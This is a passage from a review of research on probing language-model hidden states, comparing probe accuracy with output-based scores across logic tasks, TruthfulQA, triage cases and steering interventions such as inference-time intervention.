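| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
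| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The larger models' margins are roughly centred on zero, so a fitted cut-off barely helps them when they have to choose YES or NO. The probe's advantage also shrinks to about a hundredth, and at 8B its 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero.

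The questions were too easy for the 4B and 8B models to show whether the probe's advantage over the margin really shrinks with scale, so the results don't establish that hidden states matter less in larger models. With an AUROC of 0.979, the margin puts only 2.1% of valid-invalid pairs in the wrong order, which leaves the probe little room to improve. It is fairer to compare the share of those mistakes that the probe avoids, which is about two thirds at 0.6B and still 40% to 50% at the larger sizes. The probes also differed slightly, since the one for the smallest model used the hidden state at the answer token and the others used the last token of the prompt.

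### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

If a model's answers are uninformative, the margin and a probe together can help to find out why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What should recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a different cut-off, or a prompt that recentres the margins |
| Concealment | about 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
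| Absence | low | about as low | nothing, since there is no further answer to decode |

"Concealment" here means only that the model's readout misses the information, and implies no intent to hide it. The regimes can also occur together. On the logic questions, Qwen3 0.6B is mainly miscalibrated, but it also shows a little concealment, because the probe ranks the questions somewhat better than the margin does.

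To check that the method didn't find hidden answers everywhere, Villuri and colleagues tried it on a task that the model couldn't do. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Each wrong answer was the right answer to another question in the same group, so the coordinates alone couldn't show that it was wrong. A probe given only the candidate answer had an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

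Qwen3 0.6B again answered YES to everything. On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. This is good evidence that the probe does not produce the answers itself, at least when the test data contain no surface cues. The information could still be present in a more complicated encoding, which a linear probe can miss.

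The shorter routes, of two or three moves, give less support to the general claim that hidden knowledge is mostly in the output. On these routes the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The gap of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic test, and the margin carried less than half of the probe's advantage over chance. So concealment mattered more than miscalibration in the task that best controls for surface cues, when the model could partly do it. More tasks like this would be useful, at a difficulty where larger models also get some questions wrong. The test also lacks a pure case of concealment, in which the probe has a high AUROC and the margin about 0.5, so the method's ability to identify one is still mostly theoretical.

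### Failures that no cut-off can repair

Choosing a better cut-off can improve a model's answers when its scores rank the cases well, but it can't correct a reversed ranking. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the larger models' margins were sometimes higher for invalid conclusions than for valid ones. With one order of the options, Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning that invalid conclusions scored higher in 97% of pairs. Anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the information by swapping the letters, but moving the cut-off left accuracy at about 50%.

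Villuri and colleagues suggest that the model evaluated the conclusion correctly and then attached the wrong letter. This fits the account in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), in which a model answers a multiple-choice question in two stages, first selecting an answer and then linking it to a symbol.

Reversals also occur with ordinary words. In Laubrock's authorship experiment, probes could separate human from AI texts in all the models, but in 23 of 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer more than 95% of the time. A threshold offset could produce such uniform answers, but some of the rankings behind them were worse than chance. On newspaper articles, the assistant version of Qwen3 8B had a ranking equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.24, so human texts generally scored higher for "AI" than AI texts did. Laubrock points out that an offset can't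 cause this reversal because it affects all texts alike.

But the authorship test doesn't necessarily show that the models misread their own hidden states. Laubrock found that the signs of AI writing differed between kinds of text, so a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages the wrong way round. A model that applied one rule to every kind of text could make the same mistake.

A second test avoids that problem. Laubrock asked models about statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. The base version of the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus answered "False" almost every time, and its margins had an AUROC of about 0.27, although a probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The model may have been judging whether the city and country belonged together and ignoring the "not", but Laubrock didn't check this statement by statement.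 Fine-tuning on example dialogues corrected the ranking completely, while the probe's score stayed the same. Two of the six base models judged these statements perfectly even before fine-tuning. A model that always gives the same answer may need a new cut-off or a different way of reading its hidden states, and the only way to tell which is to check how its margins rank the statements.

Free-form replies can also fail because they contain no answer. Qwen3 8B did worse than Qwen3 4B when it could write anything, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its accuracy on the rest was 93.7%. Counting the 113 replies as errors makes sense when scoring the model's usefulness, but they contain no stated answer for its internal state to disagree with. Output probabilities are an imperfect substitute for the text. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that on multiple-choice questions,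 the first token's probabilities often misrepresented what instruction-tuned models went on to write. An evaluator who compares a probe only with those probabilities may therefore be comparing it with an answer the model would not give.

A probe can also partly correct ordinary mistakes. Qwen3 4B got 82 of the 1,200 logic questions wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, against 93.2% for the model, so it must have got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would have produced a net gain of about 22 correct answers.

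### When the model writes the conclusion

These comparisons all depend on the model having only two possible answers. When a model writes an answer in its own words, the text contains many clues to whether the answer is right, and a probe may just be picking up those clues. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves and had two frontier language models judge what they wrote. They tried to predict the judgments from hidden states, and separately from ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness.

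For the 4B model, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the features didn't help. This was because the models often failed in ways anyone could see, by writing fragments or half of a conclusion.

The results also depended on how answers were labeled. When keyword matching decided which answers were correct, the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.856, close to the 0.870 of the surface features, even on unfamiliar arguments. But keyword matching partly measures what the answer looks like. Using the judges' strict verdicts instead reduced the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked. Even before the model had written anything, a baseline of four features, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted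 success better than any probe.

The hidden states may have contained more than the text did, but a probe's success on written answers is weak evidence of this unless someone has also tried to predict the same thing from the text.

### Larger models and other questions

Villuri and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on synthetic tasks in English. They suggest that the offset is a weakness of small models and disappears as models get larger. Two other studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt this, although neither compares answers with a probe.

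Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether one statement followed from another, in questions that used words like "probably" and "must". Most models favoured Yes or No regardless of the logic. Qwen3 0.6B almost always answered Yes on questions without a negation, so it was right 99.7% of the time when the correct answer was Yes and 3.0% of the time when it was No. In the same family, the 4B and 14B models leaned towards No and the 8B model towards Yes, so the direction of the bias did not follow model size.

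The strongest models had smaller biases, which partly depended on how the question was worded. On questions without a negation, Claude Opus 4.7 was about equally accurate whether the correct answer was Yes (89%) or No (87%), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99% when it was Yes and 65% when it was No. All of these figures come from the models' written answers, with reasoning turned off where possible, so they can't be used to tell whether the models ranked the questions well but had a poor cut-off, or ranked them badly.

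*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured ranking (sensitivity) separately from threshold (criterion) in 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each question asked whether it would be wise to use a certain tool in a certain situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion. Of two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, one was biased toward No and the other toward Yes. Asking four other models the reverse question, whether using the tool would be a mistake, showed that their apparent reluctance to endorse it was mostly a bias toward the word "No".

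Villuri and colleagues' evidence is correlational, so it can't show what would happen if the offset changed. Dong and colleagues partly fill this gap. They changed the hidden states directly by adding a fixed list of numbers to them, which moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. On a test of when to call a software tool, this change led a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to call the tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, and its accuracy fell by 3 points.

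## Whether the hidden state adds anything to the output

A probe can predict a model's mistakes without using anything specific to that model. Suppose a model answers questions about famous people correctly and questions about obscure people wrongly. A probe that has learned to recognise fame in the model's hidden states will predict the mistakes well. That information is real, but the number of visits to each person's Wikipedia page would also predict the mistakes well, without access to the hidden states.

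### Privileged information

Information is privileged if a model's own hidden states contain it and an outside observer couldn't get it from the question, the text or another model. An overseer who can see the output probabilities will want a probe to beat those too. That gives four comparisons:

- A classifier that sees only the question. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may only be recognising hard questions.
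- A classifier that sees only the answer's text. If it does as well, right and wrong answers may simply look different, as they did when Villuri and colleagues asked models to write their own conclusions.
- The output probabilities. If they do as well, the information has already reached the output.
- A probe on another model's hidden states. If it does as well, the information isn't specific to the model that answered.

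Most studies make only one or two of these comparisons, which is one reason why their conclusions differ.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also take computation into account. They count a model's report about itself as introspection only if it comes from a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same or less computation. Someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever isn't introspecting, because anyone in the room could read it too. Computation can also be a reason to prefer a probe that does only as well as the output, since a probe uses numbers that the model has already computed, whereas some output methods need many sampled answers to each question.

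### One probe and two baselines

On general-knowledge benchmarks, Armstrong and colleagues' simple probe always lost to lettered scoring but nearly always beat cloze scoring. Whether hidden states appear to contain more than the output therefore depends on which scoring method the probe is compared with. For an overseer, lettered scoring is the relevant comparison, because anyone can list the options in the prompt without access to hidden states.

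The probe scored 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points below lettered scoring. Its AUROC was also below the output's in every model, so a badly placed cut-off doesn't explain the gap. A logistic regression did about as well as the simple probe, and training on 200 labelled questions instead of 50 still left a gap of 8.2 to 12.8 points. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that on these benchmarks the probe mostly recovers the model's own decision about which option to choose. If so, the probe is a noisier copy of the answer and can't do much to correct it.

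Some claims that models know more than they say use an even weaker baseline than cloze scoring. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model on hidden states, trained on a few dozen known values, often estimates economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers do, especially for less common statistics. But a single written number omits the other information in the output probabilities, so this comparison can't show whether those probabilities also contained the better estimate.

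### Adding hidden states to everything else

Even a probe that loses to the output could be useful if it makes different mistakes. To test this, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a classifier on all the output information they could collect, then added hidden states and measured the improvement:

gain = AUROC (output information + hidden states) − AUROC (output information)

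The output information included the question, the text of the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities, and how much repeated answers agreed. The questions were about cybersecurity and came in two tasks. In the recall task, models had to supply catalogue numbers for software weaknesses and methods of attack, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The other task was multiple choice. The last row of the table, calculated from the reported results, gives the gain as a share of the pairs that were ordered wrongly using the output information alone.

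| | Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output information | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.822 | 0.769 |
| Hidden states alone | 0.944 | 0.915 | 0.829 | 0.792 |
| Both | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.850 | 0.808 |
| Gain | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| Gain as a share of wrongly ordered pairs | 14% | 14% | 16% | 17% |

On recall, the hidden states added almost nothing to the output information, though their AUROC of 0.944 would have looked like strong evidence for probing if reported alone. The absolute gain was about ten times larger on multiple choice, where the output information left much more room for improvement. As a share of the remaining mistakes, the gain was similar in both tasks.

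A weaker baseline would have made the hidden states seem more useful. Llama usually wrote an explanation along with its chosen letter. When Li, Ma and Wang left this explanation out of the baseline, adding the hidden states produced a gain of 0.060 instead of 0.039, although the combined classifier was no better. About a third of the 0.060 gain could therefore have come from reading the explanation instead.

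The recall baseline may be unrealistically strong. A classifier given only the numbers in Qwen's answers had an AUROC of 0.983, but the same catalogue numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier may partly have memorised which numbers Qwen tends to invent. Such memorisation wouldn't help on unfamiliar material, where the hidden states might add more.

The baseline should also include question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that when the baseline included difficulty, hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little across questions, although they still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

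### Why common misconceptions are different

Probes have their clearest advantage on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. For example, many people would say the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about marijuana, but the benchmark's answer is the loss of innocence in children. Armstrong and colleagues' probe beat the output there in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. The 40-point gap that Li, Patel and colleagues reported in 2023 also came from TruthfulQA.

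In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probes with several output scores on the same benchmark. Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The table gives AUROCs.

| | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
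| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The advantage almost disappeared on ordinary questions. On three datasets covering science, common sense and fact-checking, P(True) for Qwen2 7B had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, and a simple probe had 0.91 to 0.97. (The paper gives this model's P(True) on TruthfulQA as 0.64 in one place and 0.48 in another, but both are far below the probe's score.)

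Output scores do well on ordinary questions because the true answer is usually the one people write most often, so training on human text pushes a model's probabilities towards the truth. TruthfulQA consists of questions where the popular answer is false, and the model assigns a high probability to the misconception. Cho and colleagues argue that any score based on the model's output therefore reflects the model's belief and not whether that belief is correct.

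Training a probe on labelled examples can correct for this. Human text contains both myths and many debunkings of them, so a hidden state could represent both that people often say something and that it is false. The labels would train the probe to use the second signal. But they could also train it to follow a cruder rule, that anything resembling a popular myth is wrong, which would work only on TruthfulQA.

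Some evidence supports the cruder rule. Detectors often fail on new datasets, as Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes did, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets. Armstrong and colleagues found that their probes for different knowledge benchmarks had similar weights, while the TruthfulQA probe's weights were nearly unrelated to these. However, a more general signal does seem to exist. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets together and tested them on a held-out dataset, the average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models.

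### Judging the answer without the question

On TruthfulQA, a version of Armstrong and colleagues' probe that used only the answer text kept 96% of the original probe's accuracy. This makes sense if the probe detects truth, because many of the benchmark's answers are complete statements that a reader could judge without the question. The same probe worked on separate true and false statements without retraining, which supports that interpretation.

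But the right answers on TruthfulQA are also worded differently from the wrong ones. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six features of the answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations and hedges. Without access to the questions, it separated right from wrong answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Their online summary reports that 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A classifier that uses the meaning of the words can do better. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) in which a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on the answer options alone, picked the right one 83% of the time.

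Cho and colleagues checked for surface cues. A probe that used only answer length had an AUROC of 0.54, and their main probe still reached 0.926 on paraphrased answers it had not seen. These checks make length an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out negation, because a paraphrase of "No, that's a myth" is usually still a denial. The wording classifier's 0.715 is not far below GPT-2's 0.80, although the two studies used slightly different versions of the benchmark. Wording could therefore account for much of the probe's success on the smallest models, but it is a less plausible explanation for the score of 0.94.

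The exception for misconceptions may also be limited to smaller models. Armstrong and colleagues' probe had an advantage on every model except Qwen2.5 14B, and they suggest that the outputs of larger models come to match what the probe detects. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which introduced the benchmark of that name, found that the largest models were generally the least truthful because they had learned human misconceptions better. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the same team, reports that this trend has reversed. The most capable models now often score highest, even base models seem to improve with size, and later training improves truthfulness substantially. One 14-billion-parameter model is little evidence of where the probe's advantage ends, but it would be risky to assume that a gap measured on GPT-2 or Mistral 7B still exists in current frontier models.

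### Another model's hidden states

None of these comparisons shows whether the information is specific to the model that answered. *Masked by Consensus* tests this with probes trained to predict, from a hidden state at the end of a question, whether a particular model will answer correctly. One probe uses that model's own hidden state, and the others use the hidden states of different models given the same question. The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

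On the complete test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3 32B as a fourth model, the probe on Llama's own hidden states did no better than the best peer probe on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Gemma's own hidden states had a small lead of about 0.02 AUROC on factual questions, but they were also unusually good at predicting the other models' success, so they may just represent questions better.

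Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a peer's hidden states can predict a model's success well just because the two models are similar. To remove this advantage, the researchers tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each model's own hidden states then predicted its success better than any peer's did on all three factual datasets, but still no better in mathematics.

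The researchers' explanation is that models differ in which facts they have memorised, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on the problem itself, which every model is given. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it comes from retrieving memorised facts.

The advantage is small, though. With Qwen3 32B included, it averaged 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA across layers. The paper also gives each difference as a share of the best peer's distance from a perfect score. For Gemma, these figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 for the probe on its own hidden states and 0.50 for the probe on the best peer's, so even the better probe was barely above chance.

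The test is also biased against the peer, because when exactly one of the two models is right, any sign that the peer will succeed points to the wrong conclusion about the other model. Such a misleading sign must come from something peculiar to the peer, so the result is still evidence that some models have privileged information about their own factual memory. But an overseer has to deal with all the questions and doesn't know in advance where two models will disagree, so the results on the complete test sets are the relevant ones for oversight.

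Comparing hidden states with a weaker baseline can give a very different result. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared hidden states just before the answer with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. For Qwen3 1.7B, the hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 points or less on Kazei's own questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on TriviaQA and another set of factual questions. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Qwen3 4B had nearly the same margins as Qwen3 1.7B. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and found no equivalent step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma.

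Llama's 21 to 25 points may help predict its errors, but they don't establish that its hidden state holds privileged information. Another language model would also represent which people and places are well known, which the words of a question reveal only crudely. The larger Llama 3.1 8B had no advantage over its peers on TriviaQA in *Masked by Consensus*.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made a similar comparison with much larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its predictions were 77.6% accurate. Qwen2.5 72B, given the same training to predict Llama's correctness, reached 78.2%. These similar scores are weak evidence against self-knowledge, because Llama 3 70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time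 would have scored about as well.

In their second, more informative experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the right and wrong answers of eight models. Given only the model's name, the question and the reply, it predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B was correct with an AUROC of 0.890. On the same task, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.807, and a predictor trained only on Llama's past answers had 0.857. So a predictor with no access to the hidden states can predict errors well from the text if it is trained on several models' right and wrong answers.

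### Errors built on real associations

Some errors are hard to detect from either the hidden state or the output. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in its training text. This association is useful for many questions about his career, but here it produces a confident mistake. If the model instead names Portland as the birthplace of the unknown Brenda Johnston, it has no such association and is guessing.

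To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted an error as an association error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as a guess otherwise. By this measure, 1,406 of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors (16%) were association errors. The table gives the AUROCs of three scores for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

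| | Llama 3 8B, association errors | Llama 3 8B, guesses | Mistral 7B, association errors | Mistral 7B, guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether what it recalls is true. The probe detects guesses easily because the model recalls nothing, but the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page detects them nearly as well. Association errors are harder for the probe, which detects them somewhat better than chance. The hidden states still add most to the output on these errors, because the answer's probability and the subject's popularity don't help detect them at all.

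The overlap with correct answers arises partly because the researchers defined association errors as mistakes that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. Their probe also used the hidden state just before the model began its answer. Orgad and colleagues found more information about truthfulness in the tokens of the answer itself, so a probe applied to those tokens might do better.

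The share of these errors may be higher than 16% in everyday use. Association errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and guesses made up 34%, so association errors were nearly 30% of its mistakes on those subjects. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were guesses and 1% were association errors.

Models state both association errors and TruthfulQA's misconceptions with confidence, but probes do much better on TruthfulQA. One possible reason is that TruthfulQA's false answers resemble one another, either as well-known myths or in their wording, so a probe trained on some can recognise the rest. An association error about Obama's birthplace may have little in common with one about someone else's employer. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse a sample of the questions that led to association errors, it refused only 33% of new ones, compared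 with 82% when they did the same with questions that led to guesses.

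## Information present in the model but not used in its answer

A model that is adding two numbers may also represent whether the question is in capital letters. A probe could decode this from the hidden states, even though the capitalization has no effect on the sum. So a probe's success in decoding something isn't evidence that the model uses it. When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, the model may have computed the right answer but not used it, or the probe may have computed the answer itself from information that no later layer uses.

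### Why decoding doesn't show use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives three reasons why an accurate probe may reveal little about how a model answers. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, later layers may not use the property, and a powerful enough probe can fit noise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the hidden state, so accuracy can't show which direction the model uses, if any.

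To check for noise, researchers can train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a test in which a probe was 97.5% accurate on a real linguistic task and 91.9% accurate when every word had a random label. Encoding the labels with the probe's help took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 kilobits for the random one, so the real labels were much easier to read from the hidden states, even though the accuracies were close.

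Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the model uses the information in its answer. Showing this requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the hidden state and sees whether the answer changes. Probes and interventions can identify different states. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from certain final-layer states that no longer affected the answer, but they recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states that did affect the answer.

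Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on a truth probe. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite its hidden states as sums of learned directions, or "features". Of the 100 features with the most weight in the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's True/False margin. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

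This comparison favours the shared features, because the researchers had chosen them partly for their effect on the margin. The difference was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when they chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. In a sample of 800 statements, changing the model's answers did not raise its accuracy, and 86 of the 90 changes were from True to False.

### A triage model that misses hazards

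Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a model's mistakes in clinical triage, where the task is to pick out patients who need urgent attention. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign, and let it reply freely. A program counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, the model caught 65 hazards (45.1%) and raised 40 false alarms. A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45.1% detection rate from the AUROC, treated as 98.2%, and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

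The subtraction isn't valid, because AUROC measures ranking and 45.1% is a detection rate at a single threshold. But the probe was also 96.25% accurate at a fixed threshold, which means it made 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. The gap in detection rates was therefore between 44 and 55 points, so the published figure happens to be about right.

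Much of that gap comes from the program that scored the replies. The model often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the program's list of phrases. With a refined list, the detection rate rose to 72.9%, which leaves a gap of 17 to 27 points. The list also seems a poor fit for the 21 hazards that concerned privacy, where calling a doctor isn't the obvious advice.

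The probe's score may also overstate what the model had worked out. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A rule that labeled every physician-written case a hazard would catch 92% of hazards and classify 80% of all cases correctly without any medical knowledge. The probe used an average over all the words in the input, and its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. A classifier trained on the text alone might therefore have done nearly as well, but Basu and colleagues didn't report one.

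### Attempts to correct the triage errors

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using a model's internals to correct missed hazards. The first used a different model, Steerling 8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can set by hand. They report corrections from this method only for the physician-written cases. The other three methods used Qwen. One fixed the values of 20 sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazards. The last two subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for caught ones, and added the resulting fixed direction to the hidden state. These two are nearly the same method, since they differed mainly in the layer they changed.

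| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to high values from caught cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
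| Qwen: direction added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The changes to Steerling look like noise. Steerling initially caught 36% of these hazards. If a new reply caught each hazard with the same 36% probability, regardless of the earlier reply, it would correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the catches. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 31% of the misses and lost 62% of the catches, so it may have done little more than produce a new reply.

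Fixing the hazard features in Qwen changed no outcomes, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. Fixing random features had no effect either, so the edits may have been too weak.

Adding the direction was the only intervention that corrected more misses than it caused, and it did so only at high strength. At best, it produced a net gain of 15 detected hazards and left 60 of the 79 original misses uncorrected. This result may be optimistic because the researchers computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. They also don't report how many of the 216 benign cases that Qwen had correctly cleared became false alarms.

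The failures don't show that Qwen had medical knowledge it couldn't use. Under the refined list of phrases, 105 hazards count as caught instead of 65, so about 40 of the 79 "misses" were probably replies that recommended action in other words. The direction from missed to caught may therefore have partly encoded a style of reply, such as addressing the patient instead of the care coordinator. It was also only moderately similar to the direction that separated hazardous from benign cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50), so the experiment didn't directly test how strengthening the signal the probe reads would affect the answer.

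### The first attempt to steer towards truth

The idea of using a probe to change answers goes back to 2023, when Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention. Each attention block contains several "heads" that work in parallel, and the model LLaMA 7B has 1,024 heads in total. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each one to tell true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and chose the few dozen heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answer, they changed the output of each chosen head at every token:

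new output = old output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is a direction associated with true answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. The assistant model Alpaca rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness.

The direction that was best for reading the hidden states wasn't the best for changing answers. LLaMA 7B started at 30.5%. Using the probe's weights as the direction raised the score to 34.8%, using the difference between the average true and average false states raised it to 42.3%, and using a random direction raised it to 31.2%. In a separate comparison with less training data, worked examples in the prompt scored 49.5%, the intervention scored 43.5%, and the two together scored 51.4%.

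The intervention also seems to have changed what Alpaca wrote more than how it ranked answers. When the test compared the probabilities of the listed answers, accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. Stronger interventions made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful but is unhelpful. The gains on three other benchmarks were between 1.5 and 4.7 points.

The 40-point gap that motivated the method is also partly an artefact of comparing two different tasks. The probe judged whether a given answer was true, and guessing gets about half of such judgments right. Guessing is much less likely to succeed when a model has to write the answer itself.

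Later results have been mixed. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) found only modest gains from the method on TruthfulQA. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that steering every reply with the same strength can turn right answers into wrong ones, and it reports better scores from intervening only where needed. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark for steering in general, on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than methods based on a model's internals.

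*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated the original experiment on Alpaca and confirmed that the edits worked better at 16 heads chosen with probes than at 16 random ones. Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple edits with ones trained to make true answers more likely. With the trained edits, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training the same weights in every head. They also picked 24 heads at random and found five where editing that head alone was just as effective. None of the five had an accurate probe. So editing a head can make a model more truthful even if a probe finds little information about truth there.

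### Aligning knowledge and prediction

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) make a different change for each question, whereas Li and colleagues added the same direction to every answer. Park and colleagues train two linear probes on the same hidden state. The knowledge probe predicts the right option, and the prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. Each probe scores every option, and the weights it uses to do so span a small part of the hidden state, called the knowledge subspace or the prediction subspace depending on the probe.

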